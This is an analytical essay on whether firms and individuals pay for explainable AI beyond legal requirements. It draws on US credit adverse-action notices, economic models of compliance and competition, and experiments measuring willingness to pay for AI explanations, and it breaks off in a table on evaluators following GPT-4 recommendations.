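# Do Buyers Pay for Explainable AI? Evidence from Credit, Medicine, Insurance and EU Law

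## What an explanation is, who pays for it and who receives it

Explainable AI is a set of methods for telling people why an automated model gave the output it did. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn those reasons accurately and in a form they can use. Lenders, hospitals and insurers relied on statistical models long before today's AI, and lawmakers require many of them to explain, document or justify the models they use. Software firms sell products that help with these duties. These sales don't show whether buyers want to understand their models or only to satisfy the law. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to sell research on the inner workings of large AI models.

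### A refused loan

Upstart, a US company whose models assess loan applicants for lenders, describes a typical refusal in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. Several of the model's many inputs count how often lenders have recently checked the applicant's credit file. These counts weigh against the applicant, and the application fails. Software then groups the counts under one heading and writes a sentence to the effect that the applicant's credit report contains a high number of recent inquiries. The sentence goes into an adverse action notice, which a US lender must send when it refuses credit or worsens its terms.

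Four parties have a stake in that sentence. The vendor, Upstart, builds the model and the software that writes the reasons. The lender pays to use the model and must send the notice to the applicant, who reads it. The regulator, here the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), enforces the rule that requires the notice.

The lender pays the vendor. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q* (2025), lenders mostly pay a percentage of the value of the loans they make through the platform, and some also owe minimum fees. These platform and referral fees came to about $151 million, net, in the first quarter of 2025. Upstart therefore normally earns nothing from a refused application, although it is refusals that require notices. The company's description of its fees includes no separate charge for explanations, so it does not show what a lender would pay for a better one. The applicant pays nothing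 for the notice and cannot shop around for a clearer one.

Yet the rule exists mainly for the applicant and the public. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) identifies two purposes in the history of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: to teach people how to improve their credit or correct errors, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons. A lender gains little directly from either. It needs a notice that the regulator will accept, and the standard is modest. Under the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must give the principal reasons accurately but "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Upstart's sentence, with its "high number", tells the applicant slightly more than that, but this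 does not show whether any lender pays extra for the added detail.

The lender may even have reason to prefer an unhelpful notice, since an applicant who understands a refusal can more easily dispute it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a firm in this position chooses the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant, and that these choices can yield reasons the applicant cannot contest.

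A lender that doesn't care whether its explanations are accurate can do as much harm as one that chooses them strategically. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with Earnest Operations, a student lender, the state alleged that employees picked refusal reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors in Earnest's own models, and chose another reason when the true one was missing. The CFPB tells lenders to add the missing factor to the form, or to tick "other" and explain. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. It sometimes produced no specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the application had failed "without insight as to why the model declined the application". Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement that DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting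 models* (2025) dates to July 10, 2025. The settlement also covered allegations of discrimination, so the sum doesn't show what a bad notice alone costs a lender. The Attorney General decides whether any of the money goes to consumers.

Earnest designed at least one of its models itself, which made it both vendor and lender. In other cases, one company sells the assessment and another uses it to make the decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court faulted Dun & Bradstreet Austria for failing to explain the assessment.

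### Readable models, second-hand explanations and research on internals

An inherently interpretable model is one that a person can read directly. For example, a credit scorecard might start at 500 points, add 40 for a credit history of over ten years, subtract 30 for each missed payment and refuse anyone below 480. An applicant with a short history and one missed payment would score 470 and be refused, and that arithmetic is the whole explanation. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that there is no agreed line between interpretable and uninterpretable models, but counts linear models, standard decision trees and generalized additive models (which add up a separate curve for each input) among those that actuaries widely accept as interpretable.

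Gradient boosting, a popular method in finance, adds together a long series of small decision trees, often hundreds, so nobody can follow the calculation by eye. A firm that wants such a model but also needs reasons for its decisions can use a post hoc explanation, in which a second method examines the finished model and reports which inputs mattered. Upstart bases its notices on one such method, which uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. This lets the firm keep its model, but the explanation can be wrong as well as the model.

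Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and post hoc methods do not guarantee it. Even explanations with high fidelity have a weakness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy on the same data can rank the inputs quite differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) holds that even a faithful post hoc explanation can be arbitrary. How much this matters depends on the reader. A regulator who asks which factors the lender used can be satisfied with a faithful explanation of the current model. An applicant has more reason to complain if they spend a year improving the factor they were given and are then assessed by a retrained model that weights the factors differently.

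Mechanistic interpretability is research into how large neural networks compute their answers. Researchers look for internal components that correspond to recognisable concepts, or alter a component and observe how the output changes. Papers disagree about how to classify this work. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats it as a field distinct from both readable models and post hoc explanation, while *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) puts it on a spectrum between them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as post hoc, because a leading tool for splitting internal activity into readable parts reproduces that activity only approximately. The same survey grants that experiments which alter components give firmer evidence, though their many small findings are hard to combine into an account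 of the whole model. Under any of these classifications, someone still has to check the explanation against the model, and this matters more to a buyer than the label.

Readable models do not remove the need for checking. According to the Attorney General, Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard, with inputs and weights that people had chosen. The menu of refusal reasons still left out some of the model's education inputs. A refusal notice could therefore be false even though the model was readable, because the fault was in the office procedure connecting the two.

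### One decision, a whole model, or a record of how it was built

Explanations also differ in what they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why an applicant was turned down. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, such as which inputs carry the most weight. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, lenders put global explanations in the files they keep for supervisors and use local ones to write notices to applicants.

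Documentation, by contrast, records how people built and tested the model, including where the data came from, what the developers assumed and who approved it. US bank supervisors asked for such records in 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes the guidance's guiding principle as "effective challenge" by independent staff with enough standing to force changes. Good documentation can reveal that a model learned from unsuitable data, which an explanation of a single refusal would not show. Even complete documentation, however, can leave the model as opaque as before. A 2019 Idaho law opened all the records behind pretrial risk scores to public inspection but did not require anyone to explain a score.

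The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the reader. Commenting on a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Nat Hoopes of Upstart wanted applicants to receive digestible reasons ranked by relevance, and saw little use in overly comprehensive explanations. A bank's own model checkers would need far more detail than such a notice gives. When a law requires only that a model be "explainable", a firm can comply with whichever version is easiest to produce. The result may be a compliance artifact, a document or output made to satisfy a rule whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

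### Three tests of understanding

Whether an explanation has given anyone understanding comes down to three tests:

1. The explanation has fidelity: it matches what the model actually does.
2. Its recipient can predict, correct or act better than before.
3. Someone changes a model or a decision because of it.

For the applicant with too many credit inquiries, a technician can apply the first test by lowering the inquiry count, rerunning the model and checking whether the score rises. The second test depends on whether the applicant, after reading the notice, can spot an error in the file, guess the result of a second application, or take a step that actually improves the odds of approval. The third depends on what the lender does, such as reversing the refusal or dropping an input that proves indefensible.

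An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A list of forty inputs would not help most applicants, even if it were perfectly faithful to the model. But *Five policy uses* quotes an officer of one lender who thought the duty to give reasons made developers ask themselves, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" If a developer removes an input for that reason, the duty has changed the model before any applicant reads a notice. The paper also cites other analysts who think the notices rarely help consumers.

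Researchers seldom apply the second test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large scholarly database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss studies not mentioned in a title or abstract. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that only one in five had tested with users. Some of the trials were also weak. For example, participants might only say yes or no when asked whether they thought a method was explainable.

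### The test of payment

A buyer pays for an explanation when it gives up money or accuracy beyond what the law requires. Its willingness to pay is the most it would give up. The definition includes accuracy because a firm can give something up for a readable model without paying anyone, by accepting somewhat worse predictions and the losses that follow.

The phrase "beyond what the law compels" distinguishes derived demand, which exists because something else (here a legal duty) requires the product, from voluntary demand, which would remain if that duty were repealed. Much of what Upstart says about its explanations points to derived demand. On its *Fair lending* page, Upstart promises lenders an approach that "satisfies all legal and regulatory requirements". Dave Girouard, the company's chief executive, has described working with the CFPB every week, and at times every day, while Upstart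 developed its methods for explaining refusals. *Five policy uses* suggests that the US notice rules may have created a market for tools built specifically to meet them.

The same product can serve both kinds of demand. Upstart also shows lenders the top reasons for approving an application, although the notice rule does not require reasons for approvals. A lender might value that display for its own sake or want it for a supervisor's next visit. Because the display comes with the platform, lenders don't buy it separately, so their purchases don't show which motive applies.

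A lender's choice of a readable model is just as hard to interpret. The lender gives something up only if an opaque model would have predicted better. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* cites scholars who doubt that opaque models do predict better on the tables of applicant data that lenders use. If they are right, a bank that picks a scorecard loses no accuracy, and its choice is little evidence of willingness to pay. If they are wrong, the bank has given up accuracy, but perhaps only to avoid trouble with the regulator. That would still be derived demand, even if the rule technically allowed the opaque model, because the bank would no longer be cautious if the rule were repealed.

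### Why regulated industries are informative, and where they mislead

Regulated industries offer evidence on these points that younger markets lack. US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, long enough for habits and products to settle, and they face real penalties if they don't. Changes in the rules also occasionally show how firms respond when pressure rises or falls. The CFPB stressed the flexibility of the notice rules in 2020, then warned in 2022 that using a complex model did not exempt lenders from them. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data behind an AI refusal and let them correct it. At the federal level, Better Markets complains that new guidance for bank examiners neglects applicants whom algorithms refuse without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's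 *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

The evidence is also biased, and not always in the same direction. A legal duty can hide voluntary demand, because a bank that must buy an explanation tool has no chance to show that it would have bought one anyway. If banks spend little beyond the legal minimum, that may be partly because the minimum already covers what they want.

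The models differ as well. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of AI uses and transformers, the design behind large language models, 10%. The mix has probably shifted since then, and the Bank planned a new edition for 2026. A credit model's inputs are mostly named columns, such as income or missed payments, and a notice can cite one of them. A language model that reads a page of text has no such list, so a firm satisfied with cheap explanations of its credit model might need something quite different for its language model.

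In the same survey, 81% of the firms using AI applied some explainability method, and over half used three or more. Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of it, while 34% reported a complete one. The question covered more than why a model gave a particular output, so these answers do not prove that explainability methods fail. Firms attributed their partial understanding largely to models they had bought from others. When a lender has bought its model, applicants depend on the lender's account of it, which in turn depends on the vendor's.

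## When a firm gains by buying real understanding rather than a document

A firm with a duty to explain its model can usually meet it either by paying people to find out how the model behaves or by buying a document that looks as if someone had done so. The choice depends on what each costs, how likely an inspector is to tell them apart, and what the firm could do with the knowledge.

### A small model of the choice

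The figures in this example are hypothetical. A firm can buy nothing, buy a hollow document for $50,000, or spend $400,000 on an investigation that finds out how the model behaves. The hollow document has all the required headings but no real work behind them. There is a 10% chance that the regulator inspects the firm, and a firm with nothing to show is fined $2 million. An inspector recognises a hollow document 5% of the time and then imposes the same fine. A firm that has done the real investigation always passes.

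A firm that buys nothing faces a 10% chance of a $2 million fine, an expected cost of $200,000. The hollow document costs $50,000 and leaves a 0.5% chance of the fine, for an expected total of $60,000. The investigation costs $400,000, minus whatever the firm gains from the knowledge apart from avoiding the fine. The firm therefore buys understanding only if that gain exceeds $340,000.

Suppose the investigation has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would cost the firm $1.5 million in bad loans. The investigation is then worth $300,000 to the firm, which is below the threshold for buying it, so the firm buys the hollow document. If inspectors spot half of all hollow documents, the threshold falls to $250,000 and the firm buys the investigation.

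| Share of hollow documents that inspectors spot | 5% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of buying nothing | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected cost of a hollow document | $60,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Internal value at which the investigation pays | $340,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |

Even perfect detection leaves the threshold at $200,000, because the firm would then rather risk the fine than pay for the investigation. When detection is only 5%, doubling the fine to $4 million lowers the threshold by just $10,000, but raises what the firm would pay for a hollow document from $190,000 to $380,000. If the chance of inspection drops to 2%, the expected fine for buying nothing is only $40,000, and the firm stops buying even hollow documents. This is one possible explanation for the sales that US vendors lost when regulators loosened the rules.

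The model overstates the value of the investigation because it leaves out a drawback of finding a fault. The firm may have to disclose the fault or pay to fix it, and some firms would rather not know about it.

### Whether customers would pay for it

Some of the missing value might come from customers. If borrowers prefer a lender that explains its decisions, that lender can charge more or win business, so it has a reason to explain even without a rule. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) modeled this kind of competition in a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*.

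The two firms make their decisions in order: whether to explain, what quality to offer, and what price to charge. Customers differ in how much they care about quality and in which explanation suits their case. For example, one lender might explain its decisions mainly through credit history and another through income, and an applicant whose problem is income learns more from the second. Leaving out a constant, a customer's benefit from a firm is

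θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is quality, θ is the customer's taste for quality and p is the price. The distance d measures how badly the firm's explanation fits the customer's case, and t is how much a bad fit bothers customers. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 for none to 1 for full. When ξ is 1, the last term is zero because the explanation covers every case. Explaining costs the firm nothing.

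Mohammadi and colleagues compare mandatory and optional explanation rules. Under the mandatory rule, a policymaker sets the level of explanation, ξ, and both firms must supply it. Under the optional rule, each firm supplies either that level or no explanation.

A mandatory rule can backfire when two lenders explain in different ways and customers choose between them mainly on that basis. Each lender can charge more to the customers its explanations suit. As the required level of explanation rises, each lender's explanations also come to suit the other's customers, so the lenders can compete only on price. When both supply the same level ξ, the price is t(1 − ξ), which falls to zero at full explanation. Because the lenders have still paid for quality, they make a loss and leave the market, and their customers lose a product they valued.

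The paper's title overstates the case against regulation. Total welfare (profits plus customers' benefits) rises with the level of explanation until the market breaks down. By the paper's formulas, the best mandatory level for two firms with different methods is at least about 97% of full explanation. It can be much lower when the firms use the same method, because the paper finds no equilibrium (a pair of choices that both firms would stick to) above some level.

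The derivation also has a difficulty. At full explanation the misfit term is zero, so t should no longer matter, yet the paper's condition for the firms to settle into competing on quality still depends on t. If the firms could always compete this way, with one selling a better product at a higher price, both would be profitable under the paper's own formulas and neither would exit. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the version published in 2025, includes the AI's accuracy in the model and has the policymaker maximise consumer surplus, which is what customers gain beyond what they pay. That version still disputes the common belief that requiring full transparency raises consumer surplus.

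The optional rule is more relevant to voluntary demand. When customers choose mainly on quality, both firms offer explanations voluntarily, so a mandate adds nothing. When customers choose mainly on explanations, at most one firm offers them, and it is the one with the better product. With no rule at all, two firms with different methods choose the same level of explanation, slightly below full even though explaining is free, because withholding some keeps their customer groups separate.

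These results depend heavily on the assumption that explanations cost the firm nothing. Mohammadi and colleagues justify it by pointing to free software packages that produce explanations. But the staff who check whether the output is right still have to be paid, and their time accounts for most of the difference between $50,000 and $400,000 in the illustration above. Mohammadi and colleagues also argue that a fixed cost would change nothing in the quality-led market, since profits there are the same at any explanation level. However, if a firm earns the same with or without explanations, any cost seems to be a reason to drop them. The model also assumes that customers really get whatever level of explanation a firm offers, so it leaves out hollow explanations.

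The other doubtful assumption is that customers value explanations enough to choose a firm based on them. Experiments on willingness to pay could measure how large t is in practice. Credit poses a more basic problem, because every customer in the model buys from one of the two firms, whereas a refused applicant buys nothing. Competition for customers therefore gives a lender little reason to improve its refusal notices. In such cases, most of the $340,000 would have to come from the firm's own use of what it learns.

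### Why detection may stay low

The 5% detection rate was an assumption, but sociologists have a reason to expect real rates to be low and even to fall. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) sets out the theory of symbolic compliance, which comes from US employment law. Civil rights statutes banned discrimination without telling employers how to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. These spread from firm to firm until managers and lawyers treated them as compliance itself. Employers' lawyers took that view into court and judges came to share it, so the regulated firms had in effect written the standard by which the courts judged them. This can happen without cynicism, since a manager can sincerely believe that a grievance procedure is what the law requires.

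Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students recorded whether each judge had examined the employer's policies and procedures or had taken their existence as a sign of fairness. Other things being equal, each policy or procedure that a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. Each one that a judge examined and found adequate cut those odds by about 70%, so employers gained almost as much from a policy the judge had not examined. Judges also accepted nearly twice as many without examining them as they examined and approved. Under the policy in one harassment case, the employee was supposed to complain first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the defect but still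 ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

We can't tell from written opinions whether a policy persuaded the judge or merely gave the judge a respectable reason for a decision already made. But the pattern holds when Krieger and colleagues compare opinions by the same judge, so it is not just that pro-employer judges like to cite policies. Uncritical acceptance also grew over time. In the federal appeal courts, it rose from none of the opinions before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. *When Organizations Rule*, an earlier analysis of the same data, found uncritical acceptance most likely where employees lacked clout and where judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives.

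Explainability rules seem prone to the same process. "Explainable" is at least as vague as "non-discriminatory", the person who receives an explanation usually has little power, and few inspectors can observe how a complex model reaches its output. Vendors can tell firms what will pass. If the theory carries over, the chance of detection falls as more firms file similar documents, rather than staying fixed at 5%, because inspectors learn from those documents what a normal one looks like. The firm that spent $400,000 would then get no more credit than its competitor that spent $50,000. The comparison is limited, though, because a judge sees an employer once, whereas a bank examiner can come back the next year and ask for the data.

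Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Audit Society* (1999) that audits impose their own values on organisations, often with harmful side effects. According to LSE, organisations introduced quantitative measures to make themselves "auditable". A lender under the same pressure might choose an explanation method because it produces a tidy table every quarter, and its analysts would then spend their time on the table. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns of a related risk in the EU, where overlapping rules may make it unclear what auditors of algorithms should examine, at which stage and for what purpose.

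In The Independent in 1994, Power wrote that audits are needed, often very demanding ones, but objected to a narrow kind that crowds out other forms of accountability. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power acknowledges that auditing may add value as well as undermine it.

The court data also support that more hopeful view. When judges did examine a policy and found it inadequate, employees were far more likely to win. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the company said it had denied a woman a promotion because her husband worked there and its rules barred employing relatives. The court examined the rule and found that the company had often not applied it to men whose wives worked there, had not mentioned it to her until she complained, and would not have broken it by promoting her. She won, partly because of the employer's own policy. Krieger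 and colleagues also cite research showing that targets employers were held accountable for raised the numbers of women and minorities in management, while diversity training did little.

A document can therefore lead to real scrutiny if it contains a claim that could be false and somebody has the time and standing to check it. The remaining question is what a regulator should require firms to include.

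### Asking about a known conflict of interest

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a lender that builds a credit model and a regulator whose goals for the model differ slightly from the lender's. The model is too complex to take in whole, so the regulator sees only a simple summary of how the scores vary with a few inputs. The regulator can either allow only models simple enough to read in full or allow any model whose summary meets conditions it sets.

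Suppose borrowers with a home-equity credit line, a loan secured on their house, repay more reliably than others in good times but less reliably in a downturn. The lender cares about the average and the regulator cares about the downturn, so they disagree about how the model should treat these credit lines. A summary of how the model treats past defaults might describe the scores well overall, but the lender could still treat home-equity lines however it liked. A summary of how the model treats home-equity lines would let the regulator check that treatment, while the lender could still use everything else to predict as well as it can.

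Blattner and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let f be the prediction the lender would choose and g the one the regulator would choose. The regulator does better with a complex model and a summary whenever

error in summarising (f − g) < error in summarising g

A regulator is better off not requiring a simple model when a few inputs capture its disagreement with the firm better than they capture everything the regulator wants. Requiring a simple model makes sense when the disagreement is large or complicated, or when such a model already comes close to the regulator's ideal. If the regulator and the firm agree on every applicant's risk and differ only over which group of applicants matters most, a flexible model serves both, and requiring a simple one can create a conflict between them.

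They tried this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a card in 2012, with 518 variables for each. The regulator in this exercise wants smaller differences between minority and other applicants, and its summary covers five variables. A general explanation uses the five that best predict repayment, while a targeted one uses the five that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority. The gap in the table is the difference in approval rates when the lender accepts everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

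| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no conditions | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.103 |

The targeted explanation nearly closes the gap, and the model built under it predicts better than either simple model. Its error is still about 10% higher than if the lender were left to build its own model, so no lender would accept the condition to raise its profits. Targeting mattered less in a second exercise, in which the regulator was worried about a downturn. Either kind of explanation reduced the error in the downturn from 0.178 to about 0.156.

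The method is demanding for the regulator, which has to know what the conflict is and work out its own preferred model from data as good as the lender's. The method also doesn't protect against a fault that nobody suspects, which a broad investigation might find.

A targeted test could also change what firms buy. Suppose the illustrative model includes one that costs $120,000, always passes inspection and has no internal value. When inspectors spot half of all hollow documents, a hollow document costs the firm $150,000, so it buys the real test instead. But because the test is cheaper than the hollow document, the full investigation is now worth buying only if its internal value exceeds $280,000, up from $250,000. A well-designed rule may therefore lead firms to buy more narrow tests and fewer broad investigations.

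## What people give up for an explanation in experiments

In the duopoly model of Mohammadi and colleagues, customers care enough about explanations to choose a firm because of them. In experiments that looked for this preference, most participants said or showed that they liked explanations, but they would give up only small amounts for them, and many turned down free explanations.

### Saying yes to explanations

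Stated demand is what people say they want, and revealed demand is what they choose when choosing it means giving something up. Executive surveys measure stated demand. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that 85% of businesses believe transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust. A manager gives up nothing by agreeing with that, and the statement is about what customers want, which may not be what the manager wants. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* draws on a global executive survey from spring 2025, with 1,221 responses, about how far organisations were addressing responsible AI. Such answers show what firms report doing, but not whether they wanted to do it or had to.

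A conjoint study comes closer to revealed demand because it forces people to trade one feature against another. Respondents choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in several ways, and researchers infer how much they value each feature. If people prefer an assistant that explains itself until it costs €2 a month more than its rival, explanations are worth about €2 a month to them.

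In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) tested what over 1,000 respondents in Germany would give up for explainability in personal AI assistants. The respondents valued explainability, but even minor costs cancelled its appeal. According to a Technical University of Munich page summarising a 2021 draft of the paper, consumer demand will hardly bring about explainable AI, and regulation is needed.

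According to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024), consumers in a later Japanese study valued an assistant's transparency above its performance. This doesn't show that people would accept a much worse assistant in exchange for a transparent one, because a feature's rank in a conjoint study depends partly on how widely the researchers vary it. If the best and worst assistants on offer perform almost equally well, performance will seem unimportant.

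### Paying for advice at a lemonade stand

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) recruited 449 people in the US to run an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days. They found them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each day the players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then decided how many cups to make. The stakes were small but real, since players kept their winnings in coins worth two cents each.

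From the third day, an adviser suggested a number of cups, and players could switch to it. The advice followed the same script for everyone, but its wording differed by group. One group read only that an algorithm recommended, say, six cups. A second read that the recommendation drew on several years of data from lemonade stands. A third read that same sentence plus a mention of the player's own past sales and market demand, and a fourth read it plus a claim of 90% certainty. A fifth group had a supposedly human adviser.

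At the end, the researchers told players that advice would no longer be free and asked what they would pay for it. Players whose algorithm came without an explanation offered 1.005 coins on average. The three groups that received an explanation offered 1.774 coins, which is 76.5% more, or about a cent and a half. For comparison, a player who sold ten cups on a sunny day made about ten cents. Players given the more detailed explanations did not offer significantly more than those given the vague sentence about several years of data.

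These players were probably not paying for understanding. The experimenters had set the advice to match each day's demand exactly, apart from a planned failure on day 7, when the adviser recommended ten cups and no customers came. The sentence about years of data did not describe how anyone had arrived at the number, so it had no fidelity and could not help a player recognise a bad recommendation. It still had commercial value. After the failure, use of the advice fell by 41% among players with no explanation, but by only 16% among those who read about sales and demand and 21% among those who read about 90% certainty. A vendor could conclude that a reassuring sentence, which costs almost nothing to write, raises the price and keeps customers after a mistake, and a document with no investigation behind it would do this as well as one based on a real investigation.

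### Turning down a free explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Harvard Business School economist Alex Chan had online participants act as loan officers for a private US lender that was issuing real $10,000 loans, and offered them explanations for free. The preregistered plan, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Under the plan, a participant could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. The lender would act on a participant's answers only if a random draw selected them, so any one answer was unlikely to decide a loan.

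Half the participants were to have no stake in repayment, and the other half were to share the lender's interest in it. *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, puts the first group's bonus at a fixed $0.50 and the second group's at $1.00, dependent on repayment. Many participants could then choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself. The planned explanations ranged from a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk to a breakdown by Shapley values, which in one version covered the borrower's race and gender as well as their finances.

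According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Having a stake in repayment made lender-aligned participants more likely than neutral ones to look at the scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap in avoidance was about 10 points in one condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

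Chan attributes this to willful ignorance. A participant who learns that the AI marks down non-White or female borrowers must either knowingly accept a biased recommendation or risk some of the bonus. A participant who doesn't look can follow the AI with less guilt. To test this, Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, specified in the plan as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The gap between the two pay groups almost vanished, and it also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. A general dislike of extra reading would have produced the same gap in all these conditions.

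The motive that the comparison identifies accounts for only part of the refusals. More than half of the participants declined the explanation, and having a stake in repayment changed that share by about nine percentage points. Many of the rest may have seen no reason to spend time on an explanation that didn't affect their pay. Indifference on that scale is at least as serious a problem for a seller of explanations as avoidance is.

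When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the AI. Altiorem gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. The explanation therefore changed decisions, which was the third test set out earlier, although roughly three-quarters of participants still followed the AI. The changes also went against the recommendation that would have made the lender the most money. A lender interested only in profit might therefore pay to keep such explanations from its staff, unless it feared a discrimination case more than it valued the extra repayments.

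Chan also let participants pay a small amount to cut other participants' bonuses. They imposed penalties worth 13.3% of earnings on lender-aligned participants who had accepted biased recommendations. The penalty was 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. Avoiding this information may therefore be less attractive in a firm whose software records who declined to see it.

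### When an explanation becomes more useful and people bid less

Chan's other experiment removed the conflict between fairness and pay, leaving only the question of whether people recognise a useful explanation. The plan, Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), called for 1,000 participants in four equal groups. It ran as follows:

1. Participants saw a past loan applicant whom an AI had labelled a high default risk. They had to predict whether the applicant had repaid, and a correct prediction improved their chance of a bonus.
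2. They bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. Under the bidding method, known as Becker–DeGroot–Marschak, a participant states a maximum price and a random draw sets the actual one. The participant buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than the bid, and so gains nothing by bidding above or below the explanation's true worth to them.
3. They received a free private note. The applicant had a two-year gap in employment, which the AI had learned to associate with being fired, but this applicant had spent the time on an accredited training programme.
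4. They bid for the explanation again.

In two of the groups, participants also worked through a short guide to how the note and the explanation fit together. Under the plan, half the participants would not see a purchased explanation until they had locked in their prediction, so it could satisfy their curiosity but not improve their answer.

The note makes an explanation more valuable to anyone who can still use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of applicants with a high-risk label default, whichever feature caused the label. Without the note, a participant should always predict default and will be right 70% of the time. The explanation wouldn't change that prediction, so it is worth nothing. Now suppose the participant has read the note, and there is an even chance that the employment gap caused the label. If it did, the label is based on a mistake and the applicant repays 80%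 of the time. If something else caused it, the applicant still defaults 70% of the time. Without the explanation, the participant's best choice is to predict repayment, which is right 55% of the time. A participant who buys the explanation can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and will be right 75% of the time. With a $1 bonus for a correct prediction, the explanation is worth 20 cents.

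Participants' bids moved the other way, with their average valuation falling by 25.6% after they read the note. It rose, by 23.7%, only when they went through the two cases with the guide. Chan calls this a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people did not work out what they would do under each possible explanation before deciding what an explanation was worth. Perhaps they felt that the note had already explained the applicant, and so had no use for an explanation of the AI.

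Everyone bid first without the note, so bids could have fallen partly because people lost interest when asked the same question again. That cannot explain why bids rose among people who had the guide, since they bid in the same order. But the guide may itself have hinted that they should bid more, because it taught them how useful an explanation can be.

This result is more hopeful for vendors than the one on avoidance. An underwriter often has information about an applicant that the model lacks, and may undervalue an explanation until someone shows how to combine it with that information. Showing this could raise sales to the underwriter, but it would do little to persuade a buyer who already understands what the explanation might reveal and prefers not to see it.

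### Reviewers who followed the AI more closely

Explanations can also be worth less than they seem. In a trade-press article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reported on research in which 228 evaluators made worse decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Of these evaluators, 72 were experts and 156 were not, including 113 business undergraduates (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage*), although Wright described the whole group as experienced.

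Evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the same recommendations plus a written rationale. The table gives the share of decisions that agreed with the AI's recommendation, which evaluators in the first column could not see.

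| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
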